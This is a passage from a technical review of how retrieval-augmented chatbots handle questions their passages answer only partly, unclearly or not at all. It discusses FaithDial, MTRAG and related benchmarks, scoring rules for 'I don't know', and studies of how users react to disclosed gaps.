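Mohammadi tested this with three-part questions. A model received a short text covering one, two or all three parts, and a second model judged its reply to each part separately. Many of the texts suggested an answer to a part they did not cover. In one case, a user asked whether they had to pay the UK's health surcharge for visa applicants, whether healthcare was then free, and whether their family was covered. According to the text, the user had to pay, and family members had the same entitlement as the main visa holder. The text did not specify what the payment buys, but a reader could easily conclude that healthcare would be free for the whole family.

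When the prompt only described the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when it did not cover part of the question. The instruction had a small downside for Llama, which now left 7% of the covered parts unanswered. This was a pilot with two small models and 30 cases, all written by one person. The scoring also accepted silence about a missing part as correct, so the results don't show how often the models told the user that the material didn't cover it.

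Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the text. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and a statement that many job sites prohibit bots became an unqualified "no". Such changes are hard to detect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers to covered parts, it flagged an added claim in 2% of them. When Mohammadi had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same answers, the figure was 17%. For Llama's answers, it rose from 8% to 19%.

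Evidence can also be partial because it lacks detail. *CLADE* (2026) uses medical questions such as which disease lovastatin treats, where the correct answer is familial hyperlipidemia but the passage names only the broader family of diseases. Across 856 questions, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 13.8 percentage points less often with such passages than with passages that did not mention the answer. When the models had to write the answer themselves, none gave the exact disease from such a passage. Neither instructing the models to abstain nor using a model with 14 billion parameters solved the problem. The passages do support a less specific reply, which could name the family and add that the exact disease is missing.

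Encouraging partial answers can make models less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in MTRAGEval, the same competition that Lupart and colleagues entered. The system won the part in which the organizers supplied the passages. During development, the team tried a prompt that told models to be as helpful as possible and to share partial information rather than decline. On 96 test questions, the overall score fell from 0.757 to 0.648 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because the models abstained less on unanswerable questions. A prompt that asks for partial answers should probably also ask the model to name what is missing.

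Six of the models Bondarenko and colleagues tested scored between 0.49 and 0.65 on partially answerable questions, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 on answerable ones. Only 47 questions were partially answerable, so small differences between models mean little.

### Identifying the missing fact

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to identify what evidence is missing. After each search, the model takes the question and the evidence collected so far and outputs a pair (*s*, *G*). The value *s* is true if the evidence is sufficient. If *s* is false, *G* contains one or more "gap items", each with a category, a target, an attribute and a short description.

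One of their examples is the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" The first search may show that the director is Chris Columbus but not where he was born. The target of the gap item would then be "Chris Columbus" and the attribute would be his country of birth. The system adds both to the original question for the next search. In the bank's case, the target would be the Gold card and the attribute would be its travel insurance.

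The full system answered 43.3% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, against 27.5% without the judging model. Removing that model takes away both the sufficiency check and the gap items, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The format of the gap items mattered less, as accuracy was still 41.5% when the system used a free-text description of the gap as its query.

The judging model tended to err on the side of caution. It wrongly labeled the evidence sufficient in 6.4% of cases and wrongly labeled it insufficient in 31.6%. Some of the "insufficient" labels counted as errors may have been correct. Li and colleagues counted evidence as sufficient once the searches had returned every document on the dataset's list, but the model received only sentences extracted from those documents, which could omit the decisive fact.

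The system uses the gap items only to guide the next search. After the last permitted search, it answers even if the judging model still reports a gap. *MARA* (2026) also guides the next search, using one prompt to rate evidence as sufficient, partially sufficient or insufficient, and another to produce feedback for the next retrieval step. Showing the gap to the user as well would take little extra work. From an item with "Gold card" and "travel insurance", the chatbot could write "I found no information on travel insurance for the Gold card".

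### How people react to disclosed limits

Telling people about a gap in the evidence is worthwhile only if they would otherwise miss it and can use the information. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) studied what people notice without being told, by showing 96 crowdworkers replies to ten questions that were hard to answer from the retrieved passages. Some replies contained planted errors, such as a recommendation to visit Penedès in Spain for its Malbec wine, which the region does not produce. The errors had at most a negligible effect on how correct people thought the replies were, and a missing or invalid source did not lower their confidence.

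People were better at noticing one-sidedness. In a separate experiment, 27 crowdworkers read replies that covered several viewpoints equally, concentrated on one or mentioned only one. For example, a reply about Richard Nixon's legacy could cover only the damage from the Watergate scandal or also include the later recovery of his reputation. Workers rated the one-sided replies as less diverse and less balanced. A bank customer might similarly notice that a comparison includes little about the Gold card, but would be unlikely to notice an invented insurance policy.

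In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) tested disclosure with 160 crowdworkers. Most groups saw replies with a source, a confidence score and, where one applied, a note on limitations. Others saw only the reply. People found replies without these details most useful, whether or not the replies contained flaws. They also failed to recognize limitation notes that were wrong, such as a warning about an outdated source when the real problem was that the topic was controversial. Yet 18 of the 160 commented that the information on limitations and confidence had helped them understand the system's constraints.

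The researchers suggest that the additions either cluttered the replies or made people more critical. It would be good if people were more critical of flawed replies, but they also rated sound replies lower. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the limitation notes, because they appeared together with the source and the confidence score. It also left out cases in which a system detects that it has found no answer. It is therefore weak evidence against including a specific sentence about the Gold card's insurance, which is quick to read and tells the customer what to look up.

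*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) suggests another drawback of disclosing gaps. In undergraduates' chat logs, continued use dropped about as much after replies that stated a limitation as after wrong answers. One student asked ChatGPT to explain in its own voice why it was qualified for a job, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and received a usable outline. These limitations concerned what the system could do, not missing evidence, and people who stop using a chatbot may have gone to a better source. Still, when a bank's chatbot says it doesn't have the insurance terms, it could make the reply less frustrating by telling the customer where to find them.

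### When the question is unclear

The card comparison is a clear question with missing evidence. "What is the fee on my card?" can be unclear even when the passages list the fee for every card, because the customer has not said which one they have. Rosenthal and colleagues call a question underspecified when it lacks the information needed to determine a single clear intent.

The remedies differ too. The chatbot can ask the customer which card they have, but it would need to search the bank's web pages for the Gold card's insurance terms. A question can also have both problems. If someone asks "Does my card include travel insurance?" and the chatbot only asks which card they mean, a customer with a Gold card will answer and then learn that the chatbot can't help. It would be better for the chatbot to say first that the Classic card includes insurance and that the passages don't cover the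 Gold card, and then ask which one the customer has.

For the MTRAG-UN benchmark, Rosenthal and colleagues collected underspecified questions in two ways. Some annotators wrote whole conversations that ended with one. Others wrote a single underspecified question, which the researchers attached to the end of an existing conversation. Three quarters of these questions were on the same topic as the conversation or a very similar one, and the rest changed the subject, as users sometimes do. The researchers then expanded the search query to find passages that fitted several readings of the question. A language model drafted the reference reply and people corrected it. Reviewers removed questions that the existing conversation had accidentally made clear.

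The reference replies follow three patterns, and all of them end by asking the user for more information.

| Number of plausible readings | Reply | Example from Rosenthal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Few, such as 2–3 | List the options with a short answer for each | The user may mean the astronaut Ellen Ochoa or Kalpana Chawla, with a sentence on each |
| More, such as 4–8 | List the options without details | The user may mean In-N-Out Burger, Jack in the Box, Big Boy or Chipotle |
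| Many or unlimited | Ask an open question | "Which modern smart design segment are you talking about?" |

The first pattern often works as well as a direct answer. If the bank has only two cards, the chatbot can give both fees, and the customer can pick the right one without replying.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) uses the same patterns to create training data for a small model. A large model identifies the ambiguous term, extracts its possible meanings from the retrieved document and the conversation, removes duplicates and chooses a pattern based on how many remain. People then check the result. Taking the options from the documents keeps the chatbot from inventing a card that the bank does not offer, but the chatbot can omit a card if the search missed its page.

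### Models tend to assume one reading

Rosenthal and colleagues found that models scored consistently low on underspecified questions, even though the prompt told them to ask for clarification. They usually chose one plausible reading and answered that instead.

Bondarenko and colleagues' winning system had the same difficulty. Seven models each wrote a reply, and GPT-4o-mini chose the one it judged most faithful to the passages. The system scored 0.79 on 285 answerable questions but only 0.37 on 78 underspecified ones. These scores combine faithfulness with two measures of how well a reply matches the reference reply, so they are not percentages of questions handled correctly.

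Some of the low scores reflect a convention about how to reply. One user asked when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* began and ended. The system gave the dates of several seasons, while the reference reply asked which season the user meant. Many users would be happy with the list. The system made a more serious mistake when someone asked whether "this outpatient clinic" in Minneapolis offered mental health services to veterans. The passages described several clinics, and the system assumed the user meant one of them. A veteran could go to the wrong clinic as a result, even if every claim in the reply was faithful to the passages.

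Choosing replies by faithfulness may make this worse. GLM-4.6, one of the seven models, scored 0.381 on underspecified questions when its prompt included worked examples, slightly more than the full system's 0.367. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute this to the judge sometimes choosing a confident answer over a clarifying question. This is plausible because an answer taken from the passages can get full marks for faithfulness even if it answers the wrong question. But the difference is tiny for 78 questions, and picking a reply at random scored only 0.348, so using the judge still improved the score overall.

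Worked examples in the prompt helped more than refined instructions. The examples raised GLM-4.6's score on underspecified questions by 3.7 points out of 100 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 2.1. Bondarenko and colleagues conclude that models learn unusual cases better from demonstrations than from abstract rules. However, one of their four examples abstains and the other three answer, so none shows a clarifying question. Llama also gained 2.3 points on answerable questions, so its improvement was not specific to unclear ones. The refined instructions also told models to take their wording from the passages, which may have discouraged them from asking questions and so contributed to the difference.

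The choice of model made a larger difference. Qwen3-235B scored 0.57 on underspecified questions, while the other five models with reported results scored between 0.32 and 0.37. Bondarenko and colleagues think Qwen3-235B asks for clarification more readily.

A clarifying question is only useful if it is a good one. To score replies to underspecified questions, Rosenthal and colleagues use a language model that checks whether each reply requests clarification. It agreed with the correct label for 96.2% of 80 replies, and it rejects statements such as "I can't answer because I don't have your location", which mention a gap without asking the user to fill it. But the model is given only the reply, so it would also accept a pointless question. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) sets a harder test by measuring how many nuggets the clarification restores. Its simulated user has the full request, which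 is hidden from the system. The simulated user answers only what the system asks and replies "unknown" if the request does not specify it, so a vague question gains the system little.

*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after the user has clarified the question as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn question answering. Once the bank's customer has replied "the Gold one", the chatbot still has to combine that reply with the earlier question and decide again whether its passages contain the answer.

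## Faithfulness and admitting ignorance: FaithDial

When the retrieved passages lack the answer, a chatbot should say only what they support and admit what it doesn't know. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of conversations in which a bot does both. It contains 5,649 dialogues with 50,761 utterances, and researchers use it to train and test chatbots. Each of the bot's turns comes with a short text from Wikipedia, usually one sentence, which Dziri and colleagues call the knowledge. The bot may state only what this text supports.

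### Faithfulness as entailment

Let *K* be the set of facts supplied for a turn and *u* the bot's utterance. The utterance is faithful if and only if *K* has a non-empty subset Γ that entails it, written Γ ⊨ *u*. This means that *u* must be true whenever every fact in Γ is true. The bot can combine several facts, but it must rely on at least one.

According to one sentence in the dataset, waves suitable for surfing are found mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers. This entails that such waves exist away from the sea, but not that Hawaii has good waves. A chatbot that said Hawaii has good waves would therefore be unfaithful to the sentence, even though the statement is true. Conversely, a chatbot that repeats the bank's mistyped limit of €5,000 is faithful to its source, even though the limit is wrong.

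Because support from any one subset of the knowledge is enough, adding passages can never make a faithful reply unfaithful. If one bank page gives a limit of €500 and another gives €300, the reply "the limit is €500" is faithful, although Joren and colleagues would judge the two pages insufficient. This matters in RAG, where the prompt usually contains several passages, but hardly matters when the knowledge is a single sentence.

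### Hallucinations in the source dialogues

Dziri and colleagues made FaithDial by editing conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 22,311 conversations between pairs of crowdworkers. One person in each pair played a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each reply, the wizard saw extracts from Wikipedia articles retrieved by a search, and clicked either on the most relevant sentence or on "no sentence used". The instructions asked wizards to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way and not simply to parrot it. Many wizards added their own opinions and stories.

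Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, measured how often this happened. They classified replies using labels based on BEGIN, a benchmark from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021).

| Label in the audit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The knowledge supports the whole reply | A paraphrase of the supplied sentence about dragons |
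| Hallucination | The knowledge does not support the reply, whether or not it is true | The speaker's favorite version of time travel is in a Harry Potter film |
| Partial hallucination | The reply mixes supported and unsupported content | A claim to love surfing, combined with a supported description of it |
| Generic | The reply is vague and conveys no facts | "I'm not sure about that" |
| Uncooperative | The knowledge supports the reply, but the reply ignores or misleads the other person | A definition of marketing in reply to "What do you do?" |

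Two linguists labeled 200 of the wizards' replies and found hallucinations in 62.0%, most of them partial. Crowdworkers labeled 4,000 replies and found hallucinations in 74.4%. About half of the hallucinations in the linguists' sample disclosed something personal, such as a feeling or an experience. A wizard who wrote "I absolutely love to surf" may well have been telling the truth, but the sentence is false when a language model learns to repeat it.

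Models trained on these dialogues did learn to hallucinate, and some did so more often than the human wizards. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, hallucinated in 81.2% of 200 replies after training on Wizard of Wikipedia. The share of replies with no supported content at all rose much more than the overall rate, from 19.7% among the human wizards to 66.0%. Imitation of the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Dziri and colleagues suggest several others, including that a model relies too heavily on the words it has already generated, so that one error leads to the next, but they did not test them.

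### How crowdworkers edited the replies

For FaithDial, ten trained crowdworkers rewrote hallucinated replies, because deleting them all would have left gaps in the conversations. They replaced unsupported content with a paraphrase of the source knowledge. They also added facts to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation. When the knowledge did not answer the user's question, the bot had to say that it did not know and then continue the conversation using what the knowledge did contain.

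In one conversation, a user says they would love to learn to surf but are terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The supplied knowledge defines surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a moving wave, which usually carries the surfer towards the shore. The original wizard claims to love surfing, calls riding a wave exhilarating and asks whether there are many sharks nearby. In the edited version, the bot says that it can't surf because it is a virtual bot and that it is sorry about the user's fear, then uses the definition to explain what a surfer does.

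This edit made the user's next message, which asked where the wizard liked to surf, incoherent. The crowdworker changed it to ask whether there are waves outside the ocean. The knowledge for the following turn is the sentence about oceans, lakes and rivers, which answers the new question. In the original dialogue, the wizard had talked about a hidden cove with great waves.

The crowdworkers edited 84.7% of the bot's turns and 28.1% of the user's. When three other workers checked 500 of the edited replies, they judged 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia.

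### Models trained on the edited dialogues

T5, an older Google language model, hallucinated much less when trained on FaithDial than when trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Human raters found hallucinations in 23.2% of its replies after FaithDial training, compared with 55.8% after Wizard of Wikipedia training. They also rated its faithful replies as more cooperative, at 3.63 compared with 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 4.

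The best version used contrastive training, in which a model sees a faithful reply alongside up to eight hallucinated ones. If **c** is a vector that represents the conversation and its knowledge, **x⁺** the vector of the faithful reply and **x′** that of each candidate in turn, training minimizes

−log [ exp(**c** · **x⁺**) / Σ exp(**c** · **x′**) ].

This pushes the faithful reply's vector closer to the conversation's vector than the hallucinated replies' vectors are. Human raters still found hallucinations in 19.9% of this version's replies.

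Dziri and colleagues also trained a critic, a classifier that labels a reply as faithful or hallucinated. They trained it on 14,000 hallucinated replies from the original dialogues and 20,000 faithful ones, many of them edited. The critic was 86.5% accurate on held-out data of the same kind and 71.6% accurate on BEGIN, compared with 61.1% on BEGIN when trained on the best alternative dataset.

However, the critic greatly overstated progress, so the human figures are more reliable. It flagged only 4.3% of the replies from T5 trained on FaithDial, and 1.4% of those from the contrastive version. This may be partly because the critic had learned to recognize the style of the edited replies, which a model trained on FaithDial imitates.

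Training on FaithDial also reduced hallucination in other conversations. On TopicalChat, a dataset of chats about subjects such as football, T5 hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies when trained on FaithDial, compared with 71.4% when trained on TopicalChat itself. However, its cooperativeness score was lower, at 3.07 compared with 3.53.

### Is "I don't know" faithful?

FaithDial requires the bot to admit ignorance, but its formal definition doesn't allow for this. The edited reply about surfing shows the problem.

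| Part of the edited reply | Does the definition of surfing entail it? |
|---|---|
| The bot can't surf | No, the sentence concerns surfers and waves |
| It is a virtual bot | No |
| It is sorry that the user is afraid of sharks | No, the fear comes from the user's message |
| A surfer rides on the forward or deep face of a wave, which usually carries them towards the shore | Yes |

Read literally, the definition applies to the whole utterance, so one of the researchers' own model replies is unfaithful. "I don't know" on its own would also fail, because no fact about surfing entails anything about what a bot knows. The attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues gives the same result, because a reader of the passage would not affirm "According to this passage, I don't know."

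In practice, Dziri and colleagues are more lenient. In one TopicalChat conversation, a user asks why the University of Iowa's visiting-team locker room is pink. T5 replies "I don't know honestly", then says that a pink room is interesting and that the highest score in football dates from 1916. The knowledge covers the pink room and the score but not the reason for the color, and the researchers label the reply faithful. In the audit, "I'm not sure about that" is labeled generic, while a reply that begins "I'm not sure, but I know" and adds a supported fact about dragons is labeled entailment. The label depends on the fact that follows and doesn't measure whether the bot was right to be unsure.

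A small change to the definition wouldn't fix this, because a single passage can support a claim, whereas a statement of ignorance depends on all the passages. Adding passages can't remove the support for a claim, but adding one page with the limit would make the statement "the passages give no limit for withdrawals abroad" false. Judging an abstention therefore means checking whether the passages could have answered the question, which is a test of answerability.

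*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful model as one that answers correctly when the context is sufficient and abstains when it is not. This definition is closer to what a bank wants from a chatbot, but it merges two properties that developers may need to measure separately. A model that abstains too often and a model that invents limits would both be unfaithful, though they need different remedies.

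Automatic scores can make the problem worse. On BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues tested measures that compare a reply's words or meaning with the source knowledge. Generic replies, including admissions of ignorance, had lower median scores than replies with unsupported claims. A developer who chose a model by such a score could pick one that invents answers, because an invented answer about surfing resembles a passage about surfing more than an admission of ignorance does.

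### Faithful replies that avoid the question

A reply can also satisfy the definition and still be unhelpful. The audit included CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained to keep its replies close to the knowledge. It hallucinated in only 36.0% of its replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, but another 42.0% were uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the supplied text without adapting them to the conversation.

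A bank chatbot could do the same when a customer asks about the daily limit abroad. The reply "Withdrawals abroad cost 2%" is true and supported by the price list, but it doesn't answer the question or make clear that the answer is missing. The customer may assume the chatbot misunderstood and ask again.

A chatbot can also avoid errors by being vague. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to cite the passages that support their replies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, didn't learn to cite, but it stopped hallucinating because it gave noncommittal replies with no specific facts. A low hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot recognizes when its passages are insufficient.

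FaithDial's editing rules guard against both habits because they require a cooperative reply as well as an admission of ignorance. But the rule to keep the conversation moving suits casual chat better than customer service. Someone who asks about a withdrawal limit probably doesn't want to hear about the history of cash machines.

### How well FaithDial tests abstention

FaithDial contains many questions that the knowledge can't answer. A linguist who examined 400 bot replies from 45 dialogues found such questions in 48% of the conversations. Of the replies that admitted ignorance, 50% responded to factual questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to requests for opinions. Only about half of these cases resemble a bank customer's question about a missing limit, because the answer to a personal question, such as whether the bot surfs, doesn't depend on what a search returns.

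FaithDial's knowledge was also selected differently from retrieved evidence. A human wizard picked each sentence to suit the reply they wanted to write, which might have had little to do with the apprentice's question. FaithDial was not designed to include the near misses that a retriever returns, such as the bank's page with the domestic limit. Editing the users' messages can also remove unanswerable questions, as in the surfing conversation, where the new question happens to fit the next sentence.

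A developer also cannot easily pick out the relevant turns. McGill NLP's *A Faithful Benchmark for Information-Seeking Dialogue*, the dataset's documentation, lists fields for the conversation, the knowledge, the original and edited replies, and their labels, but none for whether the question was answerable.

Dziri and colleagues ran one separate test with 200 unanswerable questions, in which three people judged whether each reply was appropriate. The contrastive T5 trained on FaithDial responded appropriately to 83.2% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for a T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. The Wizard of Wikipedia model also used a different training method, which ignores examples that are unusually hard for the model to learn, so the gap does not come from the data alone. But the gap is so large that FaithDial's edited dialogues probably account for much of it.

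The bigger weakness is that the test had no answerable questions for comparison. A bot that always replied "I don't know" might have done very well. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each model the same question twice, once with sufficient context and once with the key information altered or missing. On average, Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7.5% of those it could have answered. Olmo 3 7B answered 12.2% of the questions it should have declined and declined 48.4% of those it could have answered. Olmo would rank above Gemma on a test with only unanswerable questions, even though it declined almost half of the answerable ones. Most of the 39 models in the study had the opposite bias and answered too often.

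FaithDial thus provides good examples of how to admit ignorance, but it is a poor test of whether a chatbot does so at the right times. MTRAG, by contrast, records whether each question is answerable and scores "I don't know" accordingly.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent research mostly uses FaithDial to study hallucination. *HuDEx* (2025) trains a hallucination detector partly on FaithDial, after removing the generic and uncooperative replies, which matter most for abstention. The remaining FaithDial examples therefore include few bare admissions of ignorance or evasive answers. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) uses FaithDial to compare methods of choosing a model's next word, tested on Llama 2 7B.

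*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses a Claude model to judge whether replies to FaithDial conversations are faithful or hallucinated. The judge's instructions relax the original definition by accepting conversational filler and facts from earlier turns. "I don't know" would presumably pass because it adds no new facts, but so would a reply that changed the subject. Other tests are more suitable for measuring abstention, such as the 2,400 unanswerable items in Ming and colleagues' FaithEval. *Thomson* (2026), a model report that relates its tests to legal work, uses these items.

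*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating abstention from hallucination. Its method splits each reply into claims, checks them against the knowledge and earlier verified claims, and sorts the unsupported ones into contradicted claims, claims that lack evidence, opinions and abstentions. With GPT-5 as the checker, the method agreed with FaithDial's labels on 79.5% of turns, compared with 64.7% when GPT-5 judged each reply as a whole. For this comparison, the researchers had to count abstentions as unsupported claims, because the existing labels don't distinguish them.

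Those labels may also be too lenient. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students label 227 turns from FaithDial and three similar datasets, and the students disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of them. In most of these cases, they found unsupported content in replies originally labeled as fully supported. About a third of the newly flagged replies contained only subjective or uncertain statements, so some of the disagreement is about what should count as a claim.

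Only 22 of the 888 claims were abstentions, even though the researchers had deliberately added conversations that contained them. To test whether their method recognizes abstention, they used CoCoNot, a collection of single requests with no retrieved documents. The method correctly identified 90.6% of the abstentions in that collection.

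## Measuring abstention across a conversation: MTRAG and its successors

MTRAG includes both answerable and unanswerable questions, unlike FaithDial's test, which has only unanswerable ones. Katsis and colleagues designed MTRAG's scoring so that "I don't know" earns points only when it is the right reply. IBM researchers followed it in 2026 with MTRAG-UN and a competition, MTRAGEval, which reused the scoring rule. All three share a weakness in how they present unanswerable questions, which affects what their results mean.

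### How annotators built MTRAG

Professional annotators talked to a live RAG system through a custom chat application. The system combined Elser, a retriever from the search company Elastic, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. At each turn, the annotator wrote a question, and the application fetched passages and drafted a reply. The annotator then adjusted the set of passages, searching again if necessary, and corrected the reply before writing the next question. Annotators changed the reply in 92% of turns. In a second round, reviewers rejected 16 of the 126 conversations and repaired 264 replies.

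The remaining 110 conversations have 7.7 turns on average. They draw on four collections: Wikipedia pages, posts from a financial advice forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation. Each turn becomes one task, for a total of 842, in which a model receives the conversation so far and answers the last question. The earlier replies in each task are the annotators' corrected versions, so a model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes, whereas a real chatbot would.

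Annotators labeled 777 of the tasks answerable or partially answerable and 55 unanswerable. The other ten are remarks such as "thank you", which Katsis and colleagues left out of their experiments. They had asked for about 25% unanswerable questions, with no more than two in a conversation, but ended up with about 7%. They also tried generating conversations with a language model, but when they asked it for unanswerable questions, it often wrote ones that the documents answered at least in part.

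"Unanswerable" here means that the annotator found no relevant passage. Bondarenko and colleagues, who examined the later competition data, point out that an annotator's search can miss relevant passages, especially on broad questions such as how to open a small business. A chatbot with a better retriever could find an answer the annotator missed and lose points for giving it.

### Three retrieval settings

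Katsis and colleagues tested nine models, each with three different sources of passages.

| Setting | Passages for an answerable question | Passages for an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | All those the annotators marked as relevant | None |
| Reference + RAG | One or two marked passages, plus search results to make five | Five search results |
| Full RAG | Five search results | Five search results |

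The first setting simulates a perfect retriever, which returns everything relevant and nothing else. The second adds distracting passages without removing any evidence. It covers only the 426 tasks with at most two marked passages, to leave room for the added ones. The third is the setting a deployed chatbot faces.

The Reference setting is the easiest of the three for answerable questions. For unanswerable ones, it represents a situation that a bank's chatbot would hardly ever encounter, because the chatbot's search returns passages even when none of them contains the answer.

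Each setting used the same prompt, with instructions to answer from the documents in under 150 words and to say "I do not have specific information" if the documents contained no answer.

### Three measures of quality

Two of the three metrics compare a model's reply with the annotators' reference reply. The first, RB_alg, combines three automatic measures: how much of the reference's meaning the model's reply covers, how closely it matches the passages, and how similar its wording is to the reference. The second, RB_llm, is the median score from four language models that read the conversation, the passages and both replies, then rate the model's reply from 1 to 10 for faithfulness, appropriateness and completeness. The third, RL_F, is the RAGAS faithfulness measure, which needs no reference reply.

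All three metrics run from 0 to 1 in the published results, but scores aren't comparable across metrics. On answerable questions, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.81 from the language-model judges, but only 0.48 on RB_alg, which penalizes correct replies that are worded differently from the reference answer.

Katsis and colleagues also had people compare replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the annotators on 159 tasks. They then measured how well each metric's ranking of the replies matched people's preferences, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It was 0.33 for RB_llm, 0.24 for RB_alg and 0.01 for RL_F. RL_F, the faithfulness score, did track people's separate ratings of faithfulness, so it seems to measure what it should, but faithfulness did not decide which reply people preferred. None of the three metrics is precise enough to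 show which of two similarly good models is better.

### Scoring "I don't know"

These metrics are unreliable when a question has no answer in the collection. In the Reference setting, the annotators admitted ignorance in most of their replies to the 55 unanswerable questions, and their replies got only 0.18 for faithfulness because no passage supports an admission of ignorance. GPT-4o, which answered most of the questions when it should have declined, got 0.19. The language-model judges gave GPT-4o a respectable 0.66.

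Katsis and colleagues therefore override the metrics in some cases. A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, is given the question and the reply and labels whether the reply indicates that information is missing. The label is "yes" if the reply declines the question, even if it offers help with a related topic, "partial" if it answers one part and declines another, and "no" otherwise. The judge matched human labels more than 97% of the time.

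If φ is the score from any of the three metrics, the conditioned score is as follows.

| | Reply answers fully or in part | Reply says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Question is answerable or partially answerable | φ | 0 |
| Question is unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

With this rule, the annotators' replies to the unanswerable questions score 0.87 on every metric, and GPT-4o's score 0.20. The annotators' score is below 1 because the judge did not classify all of their replies as full abstentions.

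The rule doesn't distinguish between partial answers that identify missing information and those that don't. In the comparison of the Classic and Gold cards, where the passages lack two of six facts, a full refusal scores 0, which seems right, but both kinds of partial answer keep φ. Any reward for identifying the missing facts therefore has to come from the quality metrics, and RAGAS may penalize it instead.

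### The rule applied to 100 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, and any system's answers to the other 80 earn a quality score of 0.7. One system never abstains, another always does, and a third abstains on 8 of the answerable questions and 12 of the unanswerable ones.

| System | Points from answerable questions | Points from unanswerable questions | Conditioned score | Right decisions |
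|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 80 × 0.7 = 56 | 0 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Errs both ways | 72 × 0.7 = 50.4 | 12 × 1 = 12 | 0.624 | 84% |

A system that made every decision correctly would score 0.76. Without the override, the system that never abstains might score about 0.69, if judges scored its unsupported answers as highly as GPT-4o's.

A correct abstention earns 1 and a typical good answer only 0.7, so under this rule a system gains by abstaining when a question is likely enough to be unanswerable. The effect on the overall score depends on the share of unanswerable questions. In MTRAG that share is 7%, so a system that never abstains would score about 0.65, and one that abstains on exactly the unanswerable questions would score about 0.72. A developer who looked only at the average MTRAG score could easily miss that a chatbot never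 abstains.

### What the models of 2024 did

Katsis and colleagues also report answerability accuracy, the share of tasks on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain. It ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.89 for GPT-4o in the Reference setting.

These figures look better than they are, because a program that answered everything would also score high. The 426 tasks should include all 55 unanswerable ones, since those have no marked passages, so that program would be right on 371 of 426, or 0.87. Only GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.88, did better. Each model's accuracy can also be used to estimate how often it refused questions it could have answered.

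| Model | Declined, of the 55 unanswerable questions | Answerability accuracy | Refused, of the answerable questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 0.89 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 0.87 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20% | 0.87 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 0.78 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 0.71 | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 0.87 | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0% | 0.86 | 1% |

Llama 3.1 70B declined the most unanswerable questions, but it and the 8B model also answered "I don't know" too often overall. Mixtral 8x22B declined none of the 55 questions, yet its accuracy was only three points below GPT-4o's. Small differences in the first column mean little because each question accounts for almost two percentage points.

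In this setting, the unanswerable questions came with no passages. GPT-4o answered about four in five of them using only the conversation and its parametric knowledge, although its prompt included a reply to use when the documents contained no answer.

Models also drew on their memory when they did have passages. One user asked how many films the Marvel character Doctor Strange appears in, and the passages mention several but give no total. GPT-4o's reply listed *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, which the passages don't mention, and even included a note that the documents did not specify it. The annotators handled the gap well by first saying that they had no exact count, but they included *The Amazing Spider-Man* in their list of films, although the passage is about the comic of that name. Bondarenko and colleagues found similar errors in the competition's reference replies,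 such as one that mixed up the data retention periods of two IBM products.

Distracting passages lowered the quality of replies. On the 426 tasks, language-model judges gave GPT-4o 0.73 when it received only the marked passages, 0.68 when search results were added, and 0.66 with search results alone. The effect on abstention was less consistent. Adding search results lowered answerability accuracy from 0.89 to 0.86 for GPT-4o but raised it from 0.71 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. These averages don't show whether Llama abstained on more of the unanswerable questions or refused fewer of the others.

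### Search gets worse after the first turn

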